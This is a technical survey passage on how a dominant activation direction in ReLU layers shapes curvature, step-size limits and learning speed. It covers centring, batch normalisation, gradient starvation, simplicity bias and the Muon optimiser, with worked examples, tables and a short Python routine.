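If the inputs to the ReLUs in a layer of 512 units are independent standard normal numbers, the ReLUs turn about half of them into zero. The outputs have a mean of 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and a mean square of 0.5, so their variance is 0.5 − 0.399² ≈ 0.341.

Let h be the list of 512 outputs for one image, and let M be the average of hhᵀ over all images. The eigenvalues of M are the squared singular values of the feature matrix, divided by the number of images. Every diagonal entry of M is 0.5. Every other entry is the product of two means, 0.159, because the units are independent. This gives

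M = 0.341 I + 0.159 eeᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and e is a list of 512 ones. The second term acts only on the direction that gives every unit the same weight. In that direction the eigenvalue is 0.341 + 512 × 0.159, or about 82. In each of the 511 perpendicular directions it is 0.341, so the ratio is about 240.

Adding units raises the top eigenvalue but not the others:

| Units | Top eigenvalue | Other eigenvalues | Ratio | Stable rank |
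|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10.5 | 0.341 | 31 | 3.04 |
| 512 | 81.8 | 0.341 | 240 | 3.13 |
| 2,048 | 326 | 0.341 | 957 | 3.14 |

The stable rank is the total mean square, 0.5 per unit, divided by the top eigenvalue, about 1/(2π) per unit, so it approaches π.

Real units are correlated, and Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025) proved in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* that the result doesn't require independence. If the inputs x are standard normal, the input to a unit with weights w is normal with variance |w|². The unit's output has mean |w|/√(2π) and mean square |w|²/2, so the mean square is π times the squared mean for any weights. The top eigenvalue is at least the sum of the squared means, so the stable rank of a first hidden layer is at most about π for any fixed weights, with a small allowance for a finite number of images. A second theorem gives the same bound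 for a deeper layer with random weights, whatever the data and the earlier layers.

Neither theorem covers trained deep layers on real data, so Davis and Drusvyatskiy also measured the stable rank during training. It stayed small in a toy network with squared ReLUs and in a language model, where it could have been as high as 3,072.

Some activation functions avoid the problem. Tanh outputs average zero when the inputs are symmetric around zero. SwiGLU, which multiplies two different functions of the input, has an average near zero at the start of training, and its stable rank grows with the width of the layer.

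### Does the top direction identify the class?

Trained image classifiers have a similar imbalance. The top direction holds over half of the sum of squares in the ResNet-50 of Liu, Xiong and colleagues, compared with 32 per cent in the example. The ResNet's larger share may come from averaging each channel over all positions before the last layer, which reduces the variation between images but leaves the overall average unchanged. Training also widened the gap between the top few singular values and the rest over 200 epochs.

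The top direction's large share doesn't make it useful for telling images apart. In the example, the component of an image's features along this direction averages 9.03, with a standard deviation of 0.58, so it is nearly the same for all images. Images differ no more along this direction than along any other. A constant added to the next layer's output could have the same effect as this component. Davis and Drusvyatskiy note that the spike need not carry any signal about the task.

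Labels seem to matter little for the top feature vector. Liu, Xiong and colleagues compared classifiers with two kinds of networks trained without labels: autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, and self-supervised networks. Most pairs of trained networks had top vectors about 10 degrees apart. The second to sixth vectors did not consistently agree.

The shared average could explain much of this, since two random layers like the one in the example would have top vectors only about 5 degrees apart. But then the angles should have been small from the start, and they started at 70 to 80 degrees. Either the total activation varied greatly between images early on, or the top vector also contained something that the networks learned.

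*An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) shows that the cosine between the top eigenvectors with and without centring, ignoring sign, is at least the cosine between the centred one and the mean. Without centring, the top eigenvector tends to line up with the mean. The two eigenvectors therefore agree when the main variation runs along the mean, as it does if some images activate the whole layer more strongly than others. If the main variation is perpendicular to the mean, the bound is zero and the two eigenvectors may be perpendicular to each other.

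For weight matrices, the evidence comes from interpretability research. *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (Praggastis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) unfolded each convolutional layer's weights into a matrix in the usual way, then averaged the layer's response along each singular direction over all positions in an image. A direction counted as significant for a class if this average passed a high threshold for most of the class's images, usually 75 per cent. Directions that are significant for many classes correspond to something those classes share.

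In an online comment about this work, Brown reported that the top direction was systematically harder to interpret. In several layers of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, it tended to respond to a texture like fur or hair, which many classes share. Such a direction could help separate animals from vehicles, but it can't separate one furry animal from another. The finding is qualitative and rests partly on looking at images that strongly activate the direction, but it fits the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, where the strongest mode covered what all the items shared.

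### How the gradient inherits the imbalance

Write δ̄ for a batch's average backpropagated error and μ for its average feature vector. The gradient, which is the average of the products δhᵀ, then splits into two parts:

G = δ̄μᵀ + average of (δ − δ̄)(h − μ)ᵀ

The first part is a rank-one matrix whose input direction is the mean μ. Because μ is long, even a small average error makes this part large.

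If the output layer of an untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, and the classes are equally common, δ̄ is zero over the whole training set. But in a random batch of 128 images, each class's share typically differs from 10 per cent by 2.7 percentage points, so δ̄ has a length of about 0.084. With the 512 units of the example, the first part of the gradient has a strength of 0.084 × 9.03 = 0.76. If the features had no relation to the classes, the largest singular value of the second part would be about 0.4, so sampling noise alone would make the mean the gradient's top input direction.

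Real networks don't start with equal probabilities, so δ̄ also has a systematic part at first. This part shrinks quickly because a small change in the weights along μ shifts the predictions for every image. Once it is gone, the top direction of the averaged gradient can be one that separates classes, but the gradients of single batches still vary strongly along the mean.

A strong direction in the input data has a similar effect. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) analyses two-layer networks whose inputs have a spike, as in the model of Watanabe and colleagues. The first-layer gradient is approximately rank one or rank two, depending mainly on the size of the spike. One of its rank-one pieces has the spike as its input direction. Another comes from the correlation between the errors and the rest of the input, and is weaker with ReLU than with smooth activations. So the gradient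 can be nearly rank one even when the task has more than one mode.

### The largest stable step

If a layer's output is Wh and the loss is squared error, the curvatures of the loss are the eigenvalues of M. These eigenvalues have the same role as the input variances in the one-layer network.

Each step of gradient descent therefore multiplies the error along a direction with curvature λ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires

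η < 2/λ

All directions use the same step size, so the largest curvature sets the limit. With a top eigenvalue of 81.8, the limit is 0.024.

At a step size of 0.05, each step would multiply the error along the top direction by −3.1, so an error of one millionth would grow past one in size in 13 steps. The top direction still limits the step size after the network has fitted it, because any small disturbance along it, such as batch noise, would grow.

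The largest curvature also determines how slowly the weak directions learn. The table compares the example layer with a version with its averages subtracted. Both use a step size of half the stable limit, which removes the error along the most curved direction in one step.

| | Original features | Centred features |
|---|---|---|
| Largest curvature | 81.8 | 0.341 |
| Largest stable step size | 0.024 | 5.9 |
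| Steps to cut a weak direction's error to 1% | about 1,100 | 1 |

The weak directions have the same curvature, 0.341, in both columns. They learn slowly in the first only because the step size has to be small. A momentum of 0.9 helps somewhat by raising the step-size limit to 3.8/λ and lengthening the steps along steady gradients.

Nguyen, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs*, derive the limit from a bound on the loss after one step. If λ is the largest curvature and |G| the size of the gradient, a step changes the loss by at most

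−η|G|² + ½λη²|G|²

The bound on the change in loss is negative when η is below 2/λ, so the loss is guaranteed to fall. For Muon, the corresponding limit on η depends on the average singular value of the gradient. A step size above the limit can still lower the loss for a few steps when the gradient lies mostly along weak directions, until the error along the top direction has grown.

In a deep network, the curvature also depends on the layers above. Nguyen and colleagues use K-FAC, which approximates a layer's Hessian as the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one for the incoming features and one for the backpropagated gradients. The layer's largest curvature is then the product of the two matrices' top eigenvalues. For the second matrix, they use GGᵀ, where G is the layer's whole gradient, while standard K-FAC averages δδᵀ over the backpropagated gradients δ. Their version gives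 zero curvature whenever the averaged gradient is zero, so its absolute values are unreliable, but the feature matrix has the same role in both versions.

At the start of training, when the ten predicted probabilities are equal, the second factor for the output layer under cross-entropy is 0.1 for every change that raises some outputs relative to others. This lowers the largest curvature in the example from 82 to 8.2 and raises the step limit to 0.24. The factor changes as the predictions become more confident, so the step limit does too.

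### Centring and batch normalisation

Centring subtracts each unit's average from its outputs, which removes the eeᵀ term from M. In the example layer, M then has 512 equal eigenvalues of 0.341. The next layer can still represent the same functions because its bias, a learned constant added to each output, can make up for the subtraction.

With a bias, the uncentred layer is even worse conditioned than the ratio of 240 suggests. Raising the bias and raising the weights along the mean have almost the same effect on the output, so training separates the two very slowly. Counting the bias as the weight of an extra unit that always outputs 1 gives eigenvalues from 82.8 down to 0.0041, a ratio of about 20,000. Centring reduces the ratio to 2.9.

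*Batch Normalization Preconditioning for Neural Network Training* (2021) proves that centring never increases the condition number, which is the largest singular value of the feature matrix (with a column of ones included for the bias) divided by the smallest. Centring strictly reduces it if the mean is not zero and is not perpendicular to the top principal component. The proof uses van der Sluis's classical result on rescaling units, that giving every column the same length brings the condition number within a factor of √n of the best that any rescaling of the columns could achieve, where n is the number of columns.

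In *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces* (1990), Le Cun, Kanter and Solla computed the Hessian's eigenvalues for a simple network and derived its learning time from them. They used this result to argue for centring variables on zero.

More recently, *Hyperparameter Transfer for Dense Associative Memories* (2026) found the same problem in scaling up a type of network that stores and recalls patterns. With K hidden units, a batch of B examples and activations with mean m, the top eigenvalue of the summed feature matrix is about KBm². When B and K grow together, the other eigenvalues grow only in proportion to K. A step-size rule that keeps the weak directions learning at a steady pace therefore makes the top direction unstable once the network is large enough. Training runs with ReLU and SGD confirmed that the top eigenvalue grows with scale.

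Batch normalisation includes centring, but when it comes before the ReLU, as in Papyan's networks, the ReLU's outputs still have a strong average direction because its inputs are roughly those assumed in the worked example.

The normalisation after the next weight matrix deals with that average. It subtracts the mean of Wh, and since

Wh − Wμ = W(h − μ)

the result is the same as if the features had been centred before they reached W. The large eigenvalue is still present in the raw features, but it no longer makes the loss sharply curved. The output layer usually has no normalisation after it, so this protection doesn't extend to the features entering that layer.

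Nguyen and colleagues measured the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, where X holds a layer's inputs, for each layer of CifarNet, a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. XᵀX is summed over the examples, so its eigenvalues are not on the same scale as the 82 in the worked example.

| | Early layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Without batch normalisation | Smaller | About 1,000 |
| With batch normalisation | Small | Small |

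They conclude that batch normalisation keeps the inputs from concentrating along one direction. Their measurement doesn't fully support this, because the top eigenvalue also falls when all the features shrink together. Dividing it by the average eigenvalue would show whether the concentration had changed.

The effect on the usable step size is clearer. In CifarNet without batch normalisation, SGD diverged within the first few steps at the larger step sizes in a sweep from 0.0005 to 0.01. With batch normalisation, SGD trained the same network with a step size that started at 0.05 and fell linearly. The sweep changed the step size only for the convolutional layers, so a larger step in the output layer can't have caused the divergence.

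Nguyen and colleagues also tested a simpler normalisation called FrobNorm. It divides all of a layer's features by the square root of the sum of their squares, so the top eigenvalue can't exceed one. At a step size of 0.25, SGD failed to train CifarNet without normalisation but reached nearly 60 per cent accuracy with FrobNorm.

FrobNorm divides strong and weak directions by the same number, so the ratio between them stays the same. In a linear layer, dividing the features by 10 and multiplying the step size by 100 would leave training unchanged. The experiment is good evidence that the size of the top eigenvalue limits the step, but FrobNorm does not narrow the gap in learning speed between strong and weak directions. Centring does narrow it, by lowering the top eigenvalue and leaving the others unchanged.

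### Depth splits the curvature too

Unequal curvature can arise without a large mean or unequal data. *Depth, Not Data* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses deep linear networks with whitened inputs, a target whose r modes all have strength one, and weights that start out aligned with the target. Near the end of training, the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues still form two groups, and those in the upper group are L times as large as those in the lower, where L is the number of layers.

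The reason is the number of layers that can produce a given change in the output. Take a small change to the network's overall matrix that links one input direction to one output direction:

- If the network has learned modes along both directions, a change in any of the L layers can produce the link. Each layer adds the same curvature, so the total is L times that of one layer.
- If only the input direction belongs to a learned mode, the signal passes through all the layers up to the last, and only the last layer can send it to the new output direction.
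- If only the output direction belongs to a learned mode, only the first layer can connect the new input direction to it.
- If neither does, no small change in a single layer can make the link, and the curvature is zero.

There are r² links of the first kind, where r is the number of modes. A simulation with three layers, ten inputs, 16 outputs and four modes gave 16 eigenvalues near 3 and 72 near 1. With ten modes, the upper group would have 100 eigenvalues, which is also the number of outliers that Garrod and Keating predicted for ten classes using a different model.

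With three layers, the theorem guarantees that the two groups don't overlap as long as each layer's strongest mode is at most about 1.3 times as strong as its weakest. When Deng and colleagues added a tanh after every layer and varied the depth from two to seven, the ratio between the groups still followed the number of layers closely. They did not test ReLU networks or real images, where a non-zero mean and unequal input variances would add to the effect.

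Depth alone produces a much milder imbalance than the average activation does. The ratio is 7 in a seven-layer network, compared with 240 in a single layer of 512 ReLU units. Depth still lowers the largest stable step size. For target strengths of one, that limit near the end of training is 2 for a single matrix, 2/3 for three layers and 2/7 for seven.

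## How a dominant direction holds back the others

Even when the step size is small enough for stable training, a dominant direction can slow the others by changing their gradients. If the weaker directions eventually reach the strength they would have had anyway, they are only delayed, but the effect is lasting if they still haven't reached it when training ends.

### Neurons that move along one common direction

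The loss of a deep MLP often barely falls during an early stretch of training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Trap of Feature Diversity in the Learning of MLPs*, found that the features of different classes become more alike during this stretch. They trained a nine-layer MLP with 512 units per layer on CIFAR-10, using SGD with batches of 100 images. The cosine similarity between features of different classes rose until about step 1,300, less than three epochs into training. Then both the similarity and the loss started to fall.

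One proposed explanation for why a dominant direction holds back the others is a feedback loop between a layer's weights and the features entering it. Suppose one rank-one piece makes up most of the weight matrix, so that W ≈ cvᵀ, where v is a pattern over the incoming features and c is a pattern over the layer's outputs.

1. Backpropagation multiplies the error at the layer's output by Wᵀ. For every image, the gradient with respect to the incoming features is therefore close to a multiple of v.
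2. The earlier layers change in response, and the features of all images move along v.
3. The layer's own update for an image is a product δhᵀ, so it moves v towards that image's features h.
4. The features and v are now more alike, which makes the rank-one piece stronger.

Gradients from images of different classes could push v in opposite directions and cancel out. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that one or two classes dominate the early gradients. In their MLPs on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, only one or two classes had accuracy well above chance when the loss began to fall. Once the network fits those classes, their gradients shrink, the conflicting gradients of the other classes dominate, and the loop stops.

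The argument also assumes that the features already lean slightly towards a common direction. ReLU layers probably meet this condition from the start, because their average activation is positive.

The table splits the weight change that each image causes into a part that comes through the next layer's common direction and parts along perpendicular directions. It gives their average strengths, multiplied by 1,000.

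| Dataset and class | Layer | Common direction | Three other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cat | 2 | 154.0 | 11.5, 12.7, 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10, cat | 6 | 277.4 | 9.0, 8.8, 8.6 |
| MNIST, eight | 2 | 367.1 | 14.9, 16.3, 15.1 |
| MNIST, eight | 6 | 504.0 | 13.5, 11.7, 15.0 |

In layer 2, the common direction is 12 to 14 times as strong as each of the other three for cat images. But the table doesn't show that the common direction makes up most of the update. The layer has 512 units, and the squared strengths of perpendicular directions add up, so about 170 directions as strong as those three would together match the common one. The classes in the table are also the ones the networks had learned best, where the effect should be largest.

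Liu, Wang and colleagues list the convolutional network VGG-11 among the networks that go through the same two phases. But they measured the strength of the common direction only in MLPs, so it isn't clear how dominant that direction is in a CNN.

### Four ways to shorten the stall

Four ordinary training choices shortened the first phase:

- **Batch normalisation.** With a normalisation layer after each linear layer, the features became less alike from the start. Normalisation subtracts the average feature, which the loop depends on.
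- **More momentum.** Larger momentum coefficients, up to 0.9, usually shortened the phase.
- **Larger starting weights.** A nine-layer MLP got stuck when its starting weights had a tenth of the usual variance, but trained normally with the full variance.
- **A smaller L2 penalty.** This penalty is equivalent to weight decay under plain SGD. It shrinks the weak directions that could disturb the common one.

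All four fit the explanation, but at least two would also shorten a stall unrelated to a common direction. Momentum speeds up progress along any steady gradient. Cutting the starting variance to a tenth weakens the signal through nine layers by a factor of about 30,000. In deep linear networks, small starting weights are enough to cause a long first plateau and nearly rank-one weights, which would also make the features look alike.

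A better test would block only the common direction and leave the step size and starting weights unchanged. Until someone does this, the study is good evidence that features become alike during the stall, but weaker evidence that the common direction causes the stall. In the networks that did start learning, learning was delayed. Liu, Wang and colleagues treat a network that stays stuck as one whose first phase never ends.

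### Confident answers weaken the error signal

Another coupling comes from the loss function. Take two classes with labels y = +1 and −1, and a network with a single output f. The margin m = yf is positive when the network is right. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and the error signal that training sends back through the network has size

1 / (1 + e^m)

At the start of training, the margin is about zero and the signal is 0.5. At a margin of 5, the signal is 0.0067, about 75 times weaker. The signal is a factor in the gradient of every weight, including weights for features that contributed nothing to the margin.

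Suppose every image contains a strong feature with value 2y and a weak feature with value y, and a single-layer network starts with both weights at zero. The weak feature's weight then grows as follows:

| Weight on the weak feature | Time with the strong feature present | Time without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 4,407 | 8.4 |

When the weak weight reaches 1, the strong feature contributes 4 to the margin and the weak one contributes 1. The weak weight never stops growing, so its growth is only delayed, but in practice training would end long before it caught up.

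Squared loss would also hold back the weak feature here. With a target margin of 1, its weight would stop at 0.2 instead of 1, because the strong feature removes most of the error. The two features always occur together, so they form a single singular direction of the data. Cross-entropy also couples separate singular directions.

### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a related effect. In its model, all images of a class share one feature, and only some of them have a second. The common feature reduces the gradient for the rarer one, so the network learns the rarer one more slowly.

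*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) analyses the linearised version of a very wide network. The analysis uses a matrix with one row per image. Each row is the gradient of the network's output with respect to every weight, multiplied by the image's label. The paper calls each singular direction of this matrix a feature.

Let sⱼ be the strength of feature j, uᵢⱼ its weight in image i, and zⱼ the network's response to it, which measures how far the network has learned it. Without weight decay, gradient flow gives

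dzⱼ/dt = sⱼ² Σᵢ uᵢⱼ × (error signal of image i)

Under squared loss, the sum is a constant minus zⱼ, so each feature is learned independently, as in the aligned linear networks. Under cross-entropy, an image's error signal depends on its whole margin, and every feature in the image contributes to that margin. The features then stay independent only in special cases, such as when each one appears in a single image.

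"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger lowers the network's final response to the second. This is a lasting effect, since the definition concerns the end of training. The paper proves that it happens in a linearised network with two classes, cross-entropy loss and weight decay, when there are two features and the stronger one is strengthened further.

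The two features in the theorem overlap slightly. The stronger one appears mainly in one group of images and the weaker one mainly in a second group, where the stronger one also has a small weight δ. As the network learns the stronger feature, it becomes more confident about the second group, which shrinks the errors that drive learning of the weaker feature. The proof uses approximations for small δ, and Pezeshki and colleagues expect the same reasoning to hold for pairs of features in larger problems.

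One example of this effect uses two images whose features overlap more. The weaker feature has strength 2, and the weight decay coefficient is 0.1. Raising the other feature's strength from 2 to 6 increases the final response to it from 3.7 to 6.2. The response to the weaker feature falls by about a third, from 0.53 to 0.36, but doesn't disappear.

The effect can be larger in a nonlinear network. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units on two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. When a straight line couldn't separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they shifted the points slightly so that a line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. The curved boundary did not return with longer training, dropout, weight decay, Adam or batch normalisation. Batch normalisation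 can therefore shorten the stall in deep MLPs without preventing gradient starvation.

### Spectral decoupling

Pezeshki and colleagues propose replacing weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs, which they call spectral decoupling:

loss = Σᵢ [ln(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + ½λfᵢ²]

In the linearised model, the feature strengths sⱼ cancel out of the equations for the final solution. The best margin m for each image can then be found separately by solving 1/(1 + e^m) = λm. With λ = 0.1, this margin is 1.63 for every image, whatever the feature strengths.

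The penalty therefore works much like squared loss with a target of 1.63. It stops the network from continually lowering the loss by growing more confident through a feature it already uses. However, if a strong feature can bring every image to the target margin, still nothing pushes the network to learn another. The penalty should help most when the strong feature is wrong for some training images.

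They tested it on ordinary nonlinear networks, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Test | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal test images | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial images | 30.1 | 67.7 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial images | 14.3 | 24.9 |
| Coloured MNIST, colours reversed | 23.7 | 68.4 |
| CelebA faces, all images | 94.6 | 91.6 |
| CelebA faces, worst group | 40.4 | 83.2 |

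An adversarial image has small changes designed to make the network misclassify it. On CIFAR-10, the penalty more than doubled accuracy on adversarial images and left accuracy on normal images unchanged.

The task in this version of coloured MNIST is also to separate digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agrees with the label for 80 to 90 per cent of the training images but only 10 per cent of the test images. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the highest expected score is 75 per cent. A network trained on greyscale images reached 73.0 per cent.

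The penalty didn't stop the network from learning colour. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the reversed colours, the networks with and without the penalty both scored 9.4 per cent. But the network without the penalty was completely confident in its answers, while the network with it was less confident. In the network with the penalty, the shapes of the digits could therefore outweigh the colour once the digits were restored.

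In CelebA, the network must tell blond from dark hair. It is least accurate on blond men, who make up 0.85 per cent of the training images. The penalty doubled accuracy on this group and lowered average accuracy by three points.

These improvements are large, but they show what the penalty can do with favourable tuning. The researchers used the test set to tune the coloured MNIST networks, as is usual for this task. For CelebA they used a variant of the penalty with four settings, tuned separately for each class. A method that uses each image's group label still did better, at 87.8 per cent. The experiments measured only accuracy and confidence, so they don't show how fast the weaker singular directions grew.

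Starvation isn't always harmful. If the strong feature is just as reliable on new images, ignoring the weaker ones may protect the network from overfitting.

### Digits joined to photographs

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, created the joined images that Yunis later used, which place zeros above cars and ones above trucks. They trained four convolutional networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) on 50,000 of these images.

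All four reached 100 per cent accuracy. To find out which half of the image the networks used, Shah and colleagues replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a random image from either class. With random digits, the networks could no longer tell the classes apart. Random photographs did not reduce their accuracy, and the distribution of their raw outputs stayed almost the same.

The photographs were not too hard to learn, since GoogLeNet reached 95.4 per cent accuracy at telling cars from trucks without the digits. With the digits present, it was still not using the photographs when training ended, so the effect is lasting.

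Shah and colleagues ran a more controlled test on artificial data with 50 coordinates per example. A single threshold on one coordinate separated the classes, while each of the other 49 alternated between the classes in five bands. Networks relied entirely on the threshold coordinate, and scrambling the other 49 had no effect on their predictions. Without the threshold coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100 per cent accuracy using the banded ones.

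In another dataset, the networks used only the easy feature, the threshold coordinate, even though it could classify only 95 per cent of the examples correctly and each banded coordinate could classify all of them. They scored about 95 per cent on test data. A search over step size, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

Weak error signals can't fully explain that result. Examples that the threshold coordinate misclassifies should keep producing large errors, which could drive the networks to learn the banded coordinates. Training accuracy was between 98 and almost 100 per cent, so the networks probably memorised many of these examples instead of learning the banded coordinates.

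Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the effect for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The data contain a linear coordinate and a three-band coordinate, each of which predicts the label perfectly, and the remaining coordinates are noise. After a constant number of steps, the weights on the banded coordinate have hardly moved, and those on the linear coordinate are larger by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of coordinates.

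The input-output correlation matrix helps explain this. One class is in the middle band and the other is split evenly between the two outer bands, so the banded coordinate has no average correlation with the label. In Saxe and colleagues' terms, its mode has strength zero, and a linear network could not learn it. The theorem also uses hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), where m is the margin. The gradient is zero for any example with a margin above 1, so once the linear coordinate has pushed the margins past 1, no gradient remains for learning the banded coordinate.

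Shah and colleagues found that two common remedies, ensembling separately trained networks and training on adversarial examples, failed on these datasets because the networks still ignored the complex features. Blocking the top input directions did help in Yunis's experiment. This supports the idea that dominant directions were keeping the network from learning from the photographs, although he changed every layer at once.

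Morwani, Batra and colleagues later defined this preference for simple features rigorously and showed that it occurs in networks with one hidden layer, in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023). *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that the preference can do harm when some groups of images are harder for the network than others, even if the data is balanced and contains no obvious shortcut.

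### Concentrated weights and large gradients

A strong top direction in the weights may also make the gradients larger. *Dispelling the Curse of Singularities in Neural Network Optimizations* (2026) derives this for a simplified one-layer transformer with squared loss, no normalisation and a linear approximation of the softmax. It considers the key matrix, which helps determine how much each position in the input draws on the others. Let σₖ be its singular values. The size of the gradient is then proportional to

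Σₖ σₖ²αₖ

where αₖ measures how strongly the input features line up with the matrix's k-th input direction. The top direction has the largest α, so concentrating the weights there increases the gradient, even if the sum of the σₖ² stays the same. For example, suppose α is 1 for the top direction and 0.01 for nine others. If all ten directions have σ² = 1, the sum is 1.09. If the top direction has σ² = 10 and the others have zero, the sum is 10, so the gradient is about nine times as large.

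The paper also describes a feedback loop like the one in MLPs. Features that vary mostly along one direction produce updates that strengthen that direction in the weights, and the layer's outputs then become more concentrated too. But the proof that the weights become more concentrated has a gap, because it requires a constant P to be negative, and P is defined as an average of squared lengths, which can't be negative. The gradient formula uses only the size of P, so the gap doesn't affect it.

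The evidence for the loop therefore comes from measurements. In the language model BERT, the stable rank of the weights and features fell sharply early in training and then stayed low. With a step size of 0.0002, the loss jumped from 4 to 7 near step 85,800, the gradient suddenly grew, and the stable rank dropped again. With half that step size, training stayed stable.

The proposed remedy, parametric singularity smoothing, shrinks the largest singular values of the weights when the gradient becomes much larger than its recent average. At a step size of 0.0004, all three BERT training runs failed both without any remedy and with gradient clipping, which limits the size of each gradient. With smoothing, all three runs succeeded and reached a lower loss than unsmoothed runs at a step size of 0.0001. On average, smoothing changed the weights at only about 0.1 per cent of steps.

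This suggests that the top singular values contributed to the failures. A failed run permanently sets back learning in every direction, and choosing a smaller step size to avoid failure slows learning in all of them. However, a large gradient is dangerous only when the step is too long for the curvature, so these failures may be another case of the ordinary step-size limit. All the experiments used language models, and small image classifiers with batch normalisation may behave differently.

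## Updates that move every direction at the same speed

Gradient descent moves the weights along each singular direction of the gradient in proportion to its singular value. Muon keeps the directions but sets their singular values equal, so it moves the weights the same distance along each one.

### Muon step by step

Muon updates each weight matrix separately, in four steps:

1. Mix the new gradient G into a running average of past gradients, M ← βM + (1 − β)G, with β often around 0.9.
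2. Write this momentum matrix as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold its singular directions and Σ its singular values.
3. Set every singular value to one, which leaves UVᵀ.
4. Subtract the step size times UVᵀ from the weights.

If M has singular values 8, 1 and 1, the update's singular values are all 1. With a step size of 0.05, the layer moves by 0.05 along each direction, regardless of the gradient's size. Biases and other parameters that don't form a matrix need a different optimiser.

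Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, propose the same operation without momentum to shorten the delay known as grokking. On arithmetic tasks such as addition modulo a prime, plain gradient descent stalled for a long time, while their method generalised after a few epochs.

An exact SVD at every step would be slow, so Muon usually approximates step 3 with the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix products. If X = UΣVᵀ, then XXᵀX = UΣ³Vᵀ. Adding up multiples of such products therefore applies a polynomial to each singular value and leaves the directions alone. One suitable polynomial is

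p(s) = (15s − 10s³ + 3s⁵)/8

which moves any value between 0 and 1 closer to 1. Dividing M by the square root of its sum of squares first brings all the singular values into that range.

```python
def muon_step(W, M, G, lr, beta=0.9, iterations=5):
    M = beta * M + (1 - beta) * G
    X = M / np.linalg.norm(M)
    for _ in range(iterations):
        Y = X @ X.T
        X = (15 * X - 10 * Y @ X + 3 * Y @ Y @ X) / 8
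    return W - lr * X, M
```

For singular values of 8, 1 and 1, the iteration goes as follows:

| Iterations | Strong direction | Each weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each iteration multiplies a very small singular value by only 15/8, so one that starts at 0.001 reaches 0.023 after five iterations. Practical Muon therefore equalises the moderately weak directions but not the weakest ones.

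Zhang and Lin (2026) show in *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* that after K iterations, the overlap between the update and M is smaller than the exact update's overlap by at most a fraction n(8/15)ᴷ, where n is the shorter side of the matrix. For a layer with 64 rows, the bound is 2.8 after five iterations. A bound above one guarantees nothing, and it takes seven iterations to get below one. Muon's code uses other coefficients that raise small singular values faster.

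### Why weak modes finish first

Take the two-layer linear network again, with aligned and balanced weights. Each layer has strength √θ along a mode with target λ, and its gradient along that mode has size √θ|λ − θ|. Muon replaces the gradient's strength with one, so each layer's strength changes at a constant rate, upwards below the target and downwards above it. In the time unit used for gradient descent, the mode then follows

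dθ/dt = √θ sign(λ − θ)

where sign is +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. The solution is √θ(t) = √θ₀ + t/2, so a mode reaches its target at time 2(√λ − √θ₀). With the earlier targets and a start of 0.001, this gives:

| Target λ | Gradient descent, half the target | Muon, half the target | Muon, full target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.07 | 2.77 | 3.94 |
| 1 | 6.91 | 1.35 | 1.94 |
| 0.25 | 22.1 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

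The order is reversed, and the weakest mode finishes first. The two optimisers' absolute times are not comparable, because step size means something different for each. Doubling Muon's step size would halve all its times.

Muon increases the strength of every mode at the same speed, but the fraction learned differs between modes. At time 0.9, all three modes have a strength of 0.23, which is 93 per cent of the weakest target but only 6 per cent of the strongest. Muon therefore reverses the learning-speed imbalance and, in this example, shrinks it from a factor of 10.6 to 4.3.

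Depth changes the imbalance in opposite ways for the two optimisers. With L layers, the L-th root of θ grows at a constant rate under Muon. The table compares how many times longer the slowest mode takes than the fastest to reach half its target:

| Layers | Gradient descent (strong first) | Muon (weak first) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 16.1 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 15.5 | 2.4 |

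In a single-layer network trained on whitened data, gradient descent learns all singular directions at the same rate, whereas Muon creates an imbalance between them. Muon's imbalance shrinks as networks get deeper, which Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) proved for linear networks of any depth in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*.

Muon also avoids the long wait near zero. The strongest mode reaches its target at time 4.00 when it starts at one millionth, compared with 3.94 when it starts at 0.001. A mode that starts at 0.001 and has a target of zero reaches it at time 0.06, whereas gradient descent needs 1,000 units of time to halve it. As Sabanayagam and Lucey point out, an optimiser can therefore learn weak modes quickly and still remove unwanted ones quickly.

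### Finite steps and random starts

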